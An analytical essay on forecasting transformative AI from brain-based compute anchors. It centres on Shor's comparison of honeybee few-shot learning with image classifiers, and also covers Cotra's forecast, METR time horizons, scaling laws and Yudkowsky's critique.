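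Another Epoch AI estimate, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, leads to a similar date. Epoch found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would likely be the first limit. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, they will be about 59,000 times as efficient in 2030 as in 2020, so that run would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP in Cotra's terms. That is more than the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, but a third of the medium-horizon anchor.

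But growth may not continue at this rate. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020, and runs much longer than a year are unlikely. *Slowdown After 2028* contains a gloomier projection, in which training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. If transformative AI needs more compute than developers can reach by then, the remaining orders of magnitude could take decades.

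Correcting the growth rates also doesn't confirm the anchors. Alexander notes that removing all of them except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result, and he can't tell whether the weighted average was sound or lucky. When growth is faster, an error in the brain comparison matters less because it shifts the forecast by fewer years. The seven orders of magnitude that come from Carlsmith's range take about 13 years to cover at 3.6 times a year, but only seven at 10.7.

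Some critics had noticed the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a complicated model could depend on one or two vaguely estimated parameters, such as algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the evaluation group Apollo Research, expected algorithms to improve faster than the forecast assumed and thought it was overconfident because it used single values for important growth rates. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach of using biology to predict when AI will arrive.

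### Forecasting from tasks instead of brains

By late 2026 many forecasters had stopped using brains as a yardstick. The most common replacement is the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

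In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A forecaster can extrapolate this trend with no estimate of brain size or training compute:

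months = 3.6 × log₂(target ÷ current time horizon)

The target is still a matter of judgment. The AI Futures team, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, guessed that AI would begin seriously improving itself once its time horizon reached a few weeks to a few months, according to Alexander's review. If these are taken as 80 and 500 working hours, the formula gives a range of about 6 to 15 months after November 2026, or spring 2027 to early 2028. If the doubling time were twice as long, the range would be late 2027 to spring 2029.

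Cotra's time horizons measure how much experience a model needs in training before it gets useful feedback, while METR's measure how long a task takes a person. Alexander treats the two as nearly the same when he says that METR's results rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, because models can already do tasks of that length. But a model can learn from short examples and still perform long tasks, as Cotra suggested. Today's models get much of their ability from predicting the next fragment of text, which gives feedback almost immediately, and they now complete some tasks that take people more than three working days. If anything, that makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

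Extrapolating from tasks has its own weaknesses. A model that succeeds half the time is not yet reliable. Software tasks with checkable answers are also among the easiest to train for, so a trend measured on them may be a poor predictor of performance on work where success is slow to appear or hard to judge, such as running a company or choosing which scientific question to pursue. Long tasks are expensive to test because METR has to find skilled people and pay them for days of work.

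## A bee brain compared with an image classifier

If brain size is a good guide to how much computation a machine needs, a program that uses about as much computation as a bee's brain should be about as capable as a bee. Researchers can test this because computers passed that level years ago. In her 2020 report, Cotra suggested that computer vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested this claim in 2021 in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* Her study seems to be the only direct attempt to compare a small animal with an AI system on both performance and computation.

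Shor chose few-shot learning, in which a learner recognizes a new category from a handful of examples. An AI system that quickly picked up unfamiliar tasks might well be transformative, so this seemed more relevant than a task like arithmetic, where a person uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer. But any animal task involves a compromise. A bee may have inherited useful knowledge about a task that resembles its ordinary life, but it may use its brain very inefficiently on one that doesn't. Shor hoped that sorting photographs fell in between, but acknowledged choosing it mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and machines on it.

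### Sorting pictures in a maze

Shor based the bees' score on an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and three colleagues published in 2004. Other researchers have taught bees to tell Monets from Picassos and to pick out a human face, but Zhang's pictures were more like those used in AI research. They fell into four categories: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes.

The maze had three chambers in a row. On the back wall of the first was a sample picture, a disk 18 centimeters across with a hole in the middle. The bee flew through the hole into the second chamber. From there she could see through a transparent sheet to four more pictures on the far wall of the third chamber, one from each category. She then flew through a gap in the sheet and landed on a tube in the center of one picture. Only the tube in the matching picture led to sugar water.

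During training, the matching picture was identical to the sample. Zhang's team used one picture from each category, changed the sample every ten minutes, and shuffled the four choices so that a bee could not succeed by remembering a position. Testing began on the third day, after about 80 rewarded visits per bee. The bees chose the identical picture 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. They did just as well when all the pictures were new.

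In the test that mattered most to Shor, the sample was one of the training pictures, but none of the four choices was identical to it. The sugar was behind the choice from the same category as the sample. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, though nobody had trained them to match by category. When all the pictures were the same, they chose at random, so they were not finding the sugar by smell.

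The bees had already seen two of the three sets of choices in earlier matching tests, but they also did well on the third, which was new. They may have learned a little during testing, since correct choices still earned sugar and each bee made nearly 30 visits per set. It is also unclear which features they were comparing. All the landscapes had a horizon, for example, and the round flowers were all roughly symmetrical, so a bee may have needed only a few such features.

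### Finding a comparable model

AI researchers call a test with five categories and one example of each "five-way one-shot." Shor wanted a test with small images because Zhang's pictures would have looked tiny to a bee choosing from the second chamber. Shor estimated that the bee saw each picture in about as much detail as a 20-by-20-pixel image. The closest standard test was CIFAR-FS, a set of 60,000 32-by-32-pixel photographs of 100 kinds of things.

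*Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) describes the model that Shor chose. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, and a simple classifier uses the lists for the five examples to draw boundaries between the categories. The model then sorts a new image by where its list falls. Training adjusts the network over thousands of practice tasks with changing categories, until boundaries drawn from a few examples also sort other images correctly. In tests drawn from 20 categories it had never seen, the model got 72.8% right, compared with 20% for guessing.

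The bees chose among four categories, which is easier than choosing among five. To convert their score to five categories, Shor imagined a separate yes-or-no detector for each category, all with the same error rate. If the bee goes by whichever detector responds, and guesses when several or none respond, an error rate of 21% gives 60% correct with four categories and 54% with five. Shor calculated about 55% for five.

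That is well below 72.8%, but Lee and colleagues' model was the least accurate in the ranking Shor consulted, where scores reached about 90%. Shor also suspected that the bees' pictures were harder to sort, because two of the four categories were flowers.

### A thousand times more computation

For the bee, Shor used Carlsmith's method, which adds up the work of synapses and neurons, and assumed that a bee's neurons work like a human's. The central estimates are

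synapses: 10⁹ × 0.3 signals per second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

neurons: 10⁶ × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

for a total of 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Shor counted a third of this, about 4 × 10⁹, because the mushroom bodies contain about a third of the brain's neurons. It was harder to tell how long a choice takes. About ten bees made two visits each in ten minutes, which works out at 30 seconds per visit if they took turns. Shor guessed, "somewhat arbitrarily," that the choice itself took five seconds. The bee therefore used about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per choice.

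For the model, Shor started from ResNet-18, a similar network with 18 layers instead of 12, which takes about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP to process an image of 112 by 112 pixels. Scaling this down for fewer layers and a smaller image gives

5 × 10⁸ × (12 ÷ 18) × (32 ÷ 112)² ≈ 3 × 10⁷ FLOP

Shor's post has 122 instead of 112 in this calculation, apparently by mistake, and so gives a slightly lower result, 2 × 10⁷. On that figure, the bee seemed to use a thousand times as much computation as the model. But Carlsmith's figures for synapses and neurons are ranges, and their ends give very different answers:

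| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per signal | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for a billion synapses | 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| FLOP/s for a million neurons | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| A third of the total, for five seconds | 3 × 10⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10¹² FLOP |
| **Ratio to the model's 2 × 10⁷ FLOP** | **about 20** | **about 1,000** | **about 90,000** |

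The low values are unlikely to all be right at once, and so are the high values. But the table leaves out other uncertainties. Every ratio falls by a factor of five if a choice takes one second, and rises by a factor of six if it takes 30 seconds. The one-third share is also doubtful, because much of a bee's visual processing happens in the optic lobes, outside the mushroom bodies. Counting the whole brain would triple the ratio.

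### Recounting the model's computation

Shor noted that a count based on the model's design would probably be more accurate, but did not know how to do one. The calculation is short, and it changes the result considerably. Lee and colleagues' network has four blocks of three layers each. In every layer, filters three pixels square pass over the image, so

multiplications = width × height × 9 × input channels × output channels

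where each channel holds one feature that the network computes across the image. Adding up the three layers in each block gives:

| Block | Image size | Output channels | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 77 million |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 142 million |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 147 million |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 147 million |

The total is about 510 million multiplications and as many additions, or about 10⁹ FLOP, which is 50 times Shor's estimate. ResNet-18 was a misleading starting point because it shrinks the image before most of its layers process it. Lee and colleagues' network keeps the image at full size throughout the first block and has more channels in the later blocks.

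With 10⁹ FLOP for the model, the central ratio falls from 1,000 to about 20, and the full range becomes roughly 0.3 to 1,800, so the bee might even be more efficient. The bee also has to look at five pictures on every visit, while Shor counted only one image for the model. Counting five for the model too would lower the central ratio to about 4.

However, this model is considerably more accurate than the bees. Lee and colleagues also list a simpler model, a small network with 64 channels in each layer, that scored 55.5% on the same test, almost exactly the bees' converted score. The standard four-layer version has 112,320 parameters, according to *TapNet* (2019), and the formula above gives about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP per image. The ratio for this network is about 700, close to Shor's original estimate, which was far too low for the network it was meant for but happens to be about right for one that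 performs like a bee.

The small network looks even more efficient when we count parameters. A bee has about a billion synapses, roughly 9,000 for each of the network's parameters.

### One task against a whole repertoire

A bee's brain does much more than sort pictures, and Shor thought ignoring this was probably the comparison's biggest bias against bees. In the comments on Shor's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave three reasons to expect a specialized model to look more efficient: bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, they can probably sort a wider range of images than the model can, and they may sometimes know which picture is right but go somewhere else.

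Another commenter doubted the second reason, recalling that bees seemed narrow and bad at abstract shapes. Shor replied that bees had done well with them, and the post cites an experiment in which bees sorted abstract patterns by symmetry with about 85% accuracy.

Shah guessed that these considerations should change Shor's conclusion by a factor of about 50, so that a transformative model would need about 20 times less computation than a human brain, instead of 1,000 times less. He kept some of the advantage because a transformative model might need less breadth than a person has, though still far more than an image classifier. The factor of 50 is a guess, but it addresses a real problem, because the 20-fold or 1,000-fold ratio for bees, even if exact, would apply only to classifying images.

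Carlsmith had faced a similar problem when comparing image classifiers with the human visual cortex, and assumed that classification takes 0.3% to 10% of the cortex's computation. Applying the same range to a bee's mushroom bodies would reduce the original ratio of 1,000 to between 3 and 100. Shor thought that bees would still be about ten times less efficient, since they were also less accurate.

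The maze results support Shah's suggestion that the bees' scores understate what they can do. The bees found an identical picture no more often than one from the same category, so sorting pictures into categories can't have been the main difficulty. Shor blamed their eyesight. A 20-by-20 image has 400 pixels, compared with 1,024 in the model's images, and a bee that saw the pictures more clearly might have scored much higher with little extra computation. Low motivation could also have lowered their scores. Either way, matching the bees to a model with the same score probably understates their efficiency.

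### Prior knowledge and training

The bees and the model also differed in their preparation for the test. Bees may know something about flowers and landscapes from foraging or evolution, though Shor pointed out that they were no better with flowers than with the other categories. Lee and colleagues' model had been trained on the same kind of task with 48,000 labeled photographs from 80 other categories. The bees had practiced only with identical pictures, four at a time. Shor therefore concluded that bees need far fewer examples than the model, even if they use more computation.

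Some of this advantage may come from the design of insect brains. *Putting a bug in ML* (2018) describes a simulation of the circuit that moths use to learn smells. The simulation learned to read handwritten digits from one to ten examples of each, without earlier training, and did better than several standard methods, including ordinary neural networks. Digits are much simpler than photographs, though, so this is only weak evidence about the bees' task.

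One commenter objected that Shor had compared only the computation used to make a choice, when most of a model's computation goes into training. Lee and colleagues trained the 72.8% version on about 21,000 practice tasks with 55 images each. If training on an image takes three times as much computation as classifying it, the total is roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. By Shor's central estimate, a bee that makes 80 visits of 30 seconds uses about 10¹³ FLOP, several hundred times less. This comparison favors the bee, but it leaves out how earlier foraging and evolution shaped her brain, and nobody knows how to count those on the same scale as a training run.

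### Effect on the forecast

Taken at face value, Shor's ratio implies that a transformative model needs only a thousandth of the brain's computation, or 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶. When Shor put this lower estimate into Cotra's forecasting model and kept her other best guesses, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2035.

The size of the shift makes sense because, in Cotra's formula, a model a thousand times smaller needs about 250,000 times less computation to train. If the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes nearly 14 years to grow 250,000-fold.

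Shor advised readers to make a much smaller change and tentatively suggested 2045. Shah's 20-fold reduction led to about the same date, but Shah got it by dividing a ratio of 1,000 by 50. If the ratio for Lee and colleagues' model is about 20, the same correction brings it below 1, and the comparison gives no reason to expect transformative AI any sooner.

Shor also thought the result gave some support to forecasts based on brains, because a much larger gap would have cast doubt on them. That support is weak, since the plausible ratios cover nearly four orders of magnitude and only an enormous gap would have counted against the method. Shor's surprise at the result is more interesting, because Shor had expected bees to need less computation than the model. But the surprise depends on which model is compared with the bee, since the ratio is about 700 for the small network and 20 for the larger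 one.

### Few-shot vision in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Shor's comparison. The closest newer work is a simulation of a scanning bee by MaBouDi's group. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* (2025) promotes it as a guide to building more efficient robots. The simulation models how bees recognize patterns but does not compare them with a standard classifier. Image classifiers have improved enough since 2021 that their side of Shor's comparison is worth updating.

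*A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Malo, Falcão and Najman, 2026) describes a network with about 740,000 parameters that scored 71.3% on CIFAR-FS. The paper reports 56 million operations per image, apparently excluding additions; including them gives about 1.1 × 10⁸ FLOP. The network is nearly as accurate as Lee and colleagues' model and uses about a tenth of the computation.

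Accuracy also depends on training. Malo and colleagues' baseline, a simpler network, scored 56.7% after training with five categories at a time and 64.2% after training with 20. Computation per image was the same in both cases, so it is an unreliable guide to accuracy even for a single network.

Larger models have become much more accurate. Miao, Talavera and colleagues (2026), in *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification*, use estimates of how far away each part of a scene is to separate objects from their background. Their model has 22 million parameters and scored 84.3%. It takes about 9.5 × 10⁹ FLOP, not counting the separate program that estimates the distances. Set against Shor's central estimate for the bee, the four models compare as follows:

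| Classifier | Five-way one-shot score | FLOP per image | Bee's 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small four-layer network (2019) | 55.5% | 3 × 10⁷ | 700 |
| Lightweight branching network (2026) | 71.3% | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 180 |
| The model Shor chose (2019) | 72.8% | 10⁹ | 20 |
| Depth-guided model (2026) | 84.3% | 9.5 × 10⁹ | 2 |

A classifier can now get 84% right on a test where the bee's converted score is 55%, using about half the computation that Shor attributed to the bee. But much of the classifier's accuracy comes from pretraining. On another standard test, a basic version of Miao and colleagues' system scored 30.5% without pretraining and 69.1% after ordinary pretraining on images.

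General-purpose vision models also now do well on many kinds of image without special training for few-shot tasks. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports tests on 14 sets of images, with five categories and five examples of each. CLIP, an older model that learned from images and their captions, averaged 86.0%, and the newer DREAM averaged 90.1%.

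Such scores may reveal little about how well a model learns from the examples. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) describes a vision-language model that got 80% to 100% right on four sets of closely related categories after five examples of each. It did almost as well with no examples, because it could already match the categories' names to images. On microscope images of cell lines, where it had little prior knowledge, its accuracy without examples was close to chance, so it had to learn from the five examples. Unfamiliar images like these would suit a new comparison with bees, if researchers displayed them large enough for a bee to see.

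## What small brains imply for forecasts of AI

People have drawn four different conclusions about AI from what animals do with their neurons. Some think the amount of computation a brain does is a fair guide to how much a machine will need. Others think small brains show that good design can replace size, so AI may need much less computation than a human brain and arrive sooner. A third group points out that a biological neuron does more than an artificial unit, so estimates based on neuron counts would be too low. A fourth group thinks brains and trained networks are too different for anyone to infer what one needs from the other.

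### Brains as a fair guide

The bird evidence is the best argument for using brain compute to forecast AI. Bird and mammal forebrains have evolved separately for some 300 million years and look very different, yet crows and parrots match chimpanzees in most experiments with about a sixth as many pallial neurons. That gap is a problem for Herculano-Houzel's thesis, but it makes little difference to forecasts. In Cotra's formula, a sixfold change in brain compute changes the training requirement about 25-fold. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, 10.7-fold a year, that shifts the forecast by about 16 months.

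Scott Alexander makes a looser argument in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks Cotra's anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. But this is only an impression, and the anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, a range wide enough to fit most impressions of AI progress.

Comparing birds with mammals is also a weak test of whether brains can be used to forecast AI. Both have brains made of neurons and synapses inherited from a common ancestor, and natural selection limited how much energy those brains use. Birds show that a forebrain can be arranged differently without much loss of ability, but computers differ from brains in their components as well as their arrangement. The comparison also doesn't narrow the wide range in Carlsmith's conversion from neurons to FLOP/s.

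### Good design instead of size

A honeybee can learn a matching rule with about 1/8,000 as many neurons as a macaque. If matching were a good measure of general ability, a forecaster who extrapolated from the macaque would overestimate the training requirement by a factor of about ten million. The University of Sheffield concludes that robots could gather information by moving instead of relying on huge computer networks.

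*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) reaches a similar conclusion without evidence from insects, arguing that someone who understood intelligence well enough could build a mind as powerful as a person's with fewer FLOP/s than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a person perceives at a glance takes no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of steps in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps in a row, and a fast serial machine can always imitate a slow parallel one, though the reverse is not generally true. Some tasks should therefore take much less computation on a chip. *Portia*'s slow, piecemeal way of looking may similarly use more steps in a row to make up for having fewer neurons working in parallel.

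Yudkowsky adds that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, mostly because neurons have to keep pumping ions across their membranes. This argument is less convincing, because a brain could waste energy on every operation without performing any unnecessary operations.

The main weakness of the argument from small brains is that the tasks are narrow. A bee that matches colors shows that a small brain is enough for matching colors, but this may be little evidence about what it takes to run a company or prove a theorem. Yudkowsky's argument avoids this problem, but it only concerns what is possible for someone with enough knowledge, not when anyone will have that knowledge.

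### The cost of inherited circuits

A bee doesn't have to learn from scratch how to fly or dance. Its small brain shows how little computation it takes to run and adjust its circuits, but not how much it took to evolve them. A network that starts training from random values has to find its circuits as well. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors suggest how much computation that could add. They are 13 orders of magnitude apart, while a bee and a macaque differ by only four in neuron number.

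The small simulated circuits have a similar hidden cost, since nobody counts their designers' thinking in FLOP.

The evolution anchor is probably far more computation than engineers would need, because almost all of it is what animals' brains did while the animals lived. Natural selection also extracts little information from each life. The number of descendants an animal leaves is a single result that reflects its whole genome and a good deal of luck, whereas training adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples. On the other hand, evolution took place in the real world, and a developer who wanted to repeat it would have to simulate an environment as well as brains.

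A genome can specify the wiring of a small brain in more detail than that of a large one. The human genome holds only about one bit for every 25,000 synapses, so most human wiring must come from general rules of growth and from learning. A bee has only about a billion synapses, so a genome of the same length would hold 150,000 times as many bits per synapse. Bees may not use all of this capacity, since the inputs to their Kenyon cells look random. But inherited circuits could plausibly explain much more of what an insect does than of what a person does. If so, insects are a particularly poor guide to how much computation it takes to learn an ability.

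AI developers don't have to repeat the search for every task, though. Shor suggested that what a bee learns in its lifetime corresponds to what a language model learns from the examples in a prompt, not to what it learns in training. On this view, training corresponds to evolution, and a bee's 80 visits to a maze should be compared with a trained model seeing a few examples. This fits Miao and colleagues' finding that their basic classifier did far better on a few-shot test after pretraining. The search is still necessary, but a developer can do it once and then copy the trained network with very little further computation.

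### Architecture and scale in machine learning

AI researchers can separate the effects of design and size more directly than biologists can, because they can change one and hold the other fixed. Scaling laws describe the effect of size by relating a network's error to its number of parameters, training data and compute. Within one architecture, the error usually falls smoothly enough to extrapolate as these increase.

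Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute better designs save. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, undid some of the improvements from those years, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements they tested each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

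The big exception was a change of architecture, from LSTMs to Transformers. Many older language models were LSTMs, which read a text one fragment at a time and keep a running memory. The Transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017, can compare all the fragments of a passage directly. In the team's experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

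The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because the two designs have different scaling laws. Suppose ten times more compute improves a Transformer as much as 16 times more improves an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage then grows 1.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to 2023, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency. The Chinchilla rule, a better way of dividing compute between parameters and data, gave a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress the team could account for. But the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, since none of the networks they trained had more than 29 million parameters.

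These results make it hard to treat design as a substitute for size, because the best design helped most in large networks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explores an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Progress would then eventually stall if compute stopped growing, however much the algorithms improved.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that compute explains most of the performance of the best models. The training compute of the top scorers in its data rose almost 5,000-fold, a much larger factor than technical progress contributed. Technical progress mattered more for reducing the model size needed to reach a given score. This is probably compatible with the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scales. The small models in this analysis could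 answer at least some questions on a demanding multiple-choice exam, so they were probably much larger than any that Gundlach's team trained.

If brains behave like these networks, a design that works well for a bee may not be the best one for a brain 100,000 times larger. A design that works very well at human size might also give a bee no advantage, so studying bees would not reveal it.

### How much one neuron does

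Forecasting AI from neuron counts requires an assumption about what each neuron computes. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) measured this by training artificial networks to imitate simulated neurons. The first simulated neuron just added up its inputs and fired at a threshold, and a network with a single hidden unit could predict its pulses to the millisecond.

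They then tried a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, including its branching fibers. Matching it took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. Quanta Magazine (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the membrane around them is already active, so that neighboring synapses affect one another. When the team removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough, according to ELSC (2021), the team's brain research center at Hebrew University.

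St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, took this to mean that it takes about a thousand artificial units to match one such neuron. He argued that people who overlook this will probably underestimate animal brains relative to artificial networks.

But the network may have needed its roughly ten million parameters because it was the wrong kind of network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit that works more like a neuron, with several memories that fade at different speeds. It imitated the same cell with about 53,000 parameters, and a version that also grouped its inputs into branches needed only 8,000. The cell has 1,278 inputs, so the estimate fell from about 7,800 parameters per input to about six.

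This makes a large difference to brain compute. If an imitation uses each parameter once per millisecond, at two FLOP each time, the totals for the roughly 16 billion neurons of the human cortex are

10 million parameters: 2 × 10⁷ FLOP × 1,000 per second × 16 billion ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

8,000 parameters: 1.6 × 10⁴ FLOP × 1,000 per second × 16 billion ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The first total is 3,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and the second is only three times the top. Even the second is probably too high, because layer 5 pyramidal cells are among the largest and most complex neurons in the cortex. Imitating every pulse is also a stricter standard than doing the neuron's job. A robot's vision program, for example, can do roughly what a retina does without copying its cells. So neurons are probably more complicated than Carlsmith's low estimate assumes, but this experiment is not a good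 reason to go far above his high estimate.

Neuron complexity may matter more for comparisons between animals. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size imitate human pyramidal cells less accurately than they imitate rat pyramidal cells. The human cells have larger and more complex branches, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply. A human neuron may therefore do more than a rat neuron, a difference that neuron counts would not capture.

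There may be a general reason for larger brains to have more complicated neurons. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks from such units and asked how best to divide a fixed budget of parameters:

total parameters = number of neurons × (internal parameters + connection parameters per neuron)

Networks with a moderate number of moderately complex neurons predicted text best, while those with a great many simple neurons or a few very complex ones did badly. When the researchers quadrupled the budget, the best network they tried went from 512 neurons with 15 memories each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. The human and rat cells fit this pattern, but two species are hardly enough to confirm it.

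### Whether the comparison makes sense at all

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a brain's size and complexity wouldn't help forecast AI, even if biologists measured both perfectly. His essay includes an imaginary argument with Moravec, set in 1988. Moravec had predicted that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations per second by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't arrive around then. Yudkowsky thinks its arrival date depends on three things, of which forecasters can plot only the first: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge.

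Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that the forecast based on computation only sounds better because people know less about computation.

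The analogy with watts is not entirely fair. The scaling laws show that an artificial network's performance depends on its training compute in a regular way, and there is no comparable law for watts. But forecasters lack a good way to place a brain on the same scale. Shor tried to do this with the bee, and the ratio ranged from 0.3 to 1,800 for a single classifier.

Spiders are better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If matching a brain's computation were enough, he writes, supercomputers should be better at matching "the agility and vision of spiders." Shor's method for bees puts 100,000 neurons at about 10⁹ FLOP/s, which computers reached decades ago, yet nobody then built a robot that could hunt like *Portia*. Few people may have tried, but there was clearly a long gap between having the hardware and knowing how to use it.

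Alexander reopened the argument in his 2026 review of Cotra's forecast. He interprets Yudkowsky as having expected a shift so fundamental that no measure of algorithmic progress could capture it, and he sees none so far. He finds a break in the trend around 2024, when developers began to let models use much more computation to answer each question, but he thinks it is too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude.

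Critics of the review consider this break the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It sped up progress without a matching rise in training compute, the quantity Cotra was tracking. Others defend Cotra by arguing that long answers soon require a lot of compute, so the gain is a one-time boost rather than a new trend.

The method is also disputed. Multiplying five guesses, each off by about a factor of two, usually gives a result within a factor of five or so, because the errors partly cancel. But a single guess with no connection to reality can ruin the answer. Alexander notes that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. That is reassuring only if the middle anchors are sound, and there is some reason to doubt them because the same method produced the extreme ones.

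Yudkowsky has done better than Cotra on the date. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, someone would probably find faster ones first, and Alexander concedes that this was basically right. But Yudkowsky gave few numbers. *Biological Anchors* mentions his even-odds bet on 2030, which was not entirely serious. His objection is strong against using brains to derive a year, but weaker against Karnofsky's more modest use of them to judge which probabilities are hard to defend.

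### What a thousandfold error does to the date

How much this dispute matters depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If the training requirement changes by some factor, the forecast date moves by

years = log₁₀(factor) ÷ log₁₀(annual growth)

The factor has to apply to training, though, and most of the animal evidence is about the size of the brain or model. In Cotra's formula, a thousandfold change in model size changes the training requirement about 250,000-fold. The table gives the shift for both cases, and for the gap between her lifetime and evolution anchors:

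| Growth in effective compute per year | Training requirement changes 1,000-fold | Model size changes 1,000-fold | Evolution anchor instead of lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 7.5 years | 13.6 years | 33 years |
| 3.6 times (the earlier forecasts) | 5.4 years | 9.7 years | 23 years |
| 10.7 times (Crox's figure) | 2.9 years | 5.2 years | 13 years |

Shor's ratio moved the forecast by 15 years, rather than three or five, because it applied to model size and Cotra's forecast assumed slow growth. The table's figure of 13.6 years differs from 15 partly because Cotra had already multiplied the brain's computation by ten, which put the middle of Shor's range about 10,000 times below her central estimate. The evolution anchor reduced the shift because it doesn't depend on model size and so stayed where it was.

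Model size would matter slightly more under the Chinchilla rule. The rule increases parameters and data in equal proportion, so training compute rises with the square of model size. A model a thousand times smaller would then need a million times less compute, a difference of about six years at the fastest rate in the table.

Recent estimates of the growth rate are mostly high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and that algorithms have become two to six times as efficient each year. Multiplying these gives growth of 10- to 30-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold error in the training requirement shifts a forecast by only two or three years.

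Algorithmic progress is still the least certain part of the forecast. Alexander blames Cotra's low estimate of it on her choice of an easy task, image classification. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a newer estimate that the compute needed for image classification halves every nine months, compared with 16 months in the paper Cotra used. If the newer estimate is right, the easy task may not have been the main problem. However, its confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so the two estimates may not disagree.

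Gundlach and colleagues raise a more serious problem for the whole calculation. If the gains from algorithms depend on scale, they come partly from growth in compute. Slower growth in compute would then also slow the gains from algorithms, and a thousandfold error would again matter more.

### Evidence from current models

By late 2026 forecasters could study large networks directly instead of guessing from animals what such networks can do. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could write passable essays with 175 billion parameters, fewer than the number of synapses in a mouse brain. The leading companies now rarely publish the size of their models, but even a model 70 times as large as GPT-3 would have only about 12 trillion parameters. That is a twelfth of the usual estimate for human synapses, and far fewer than the 300 trillion parameters Cotra expected a transformative model to have.

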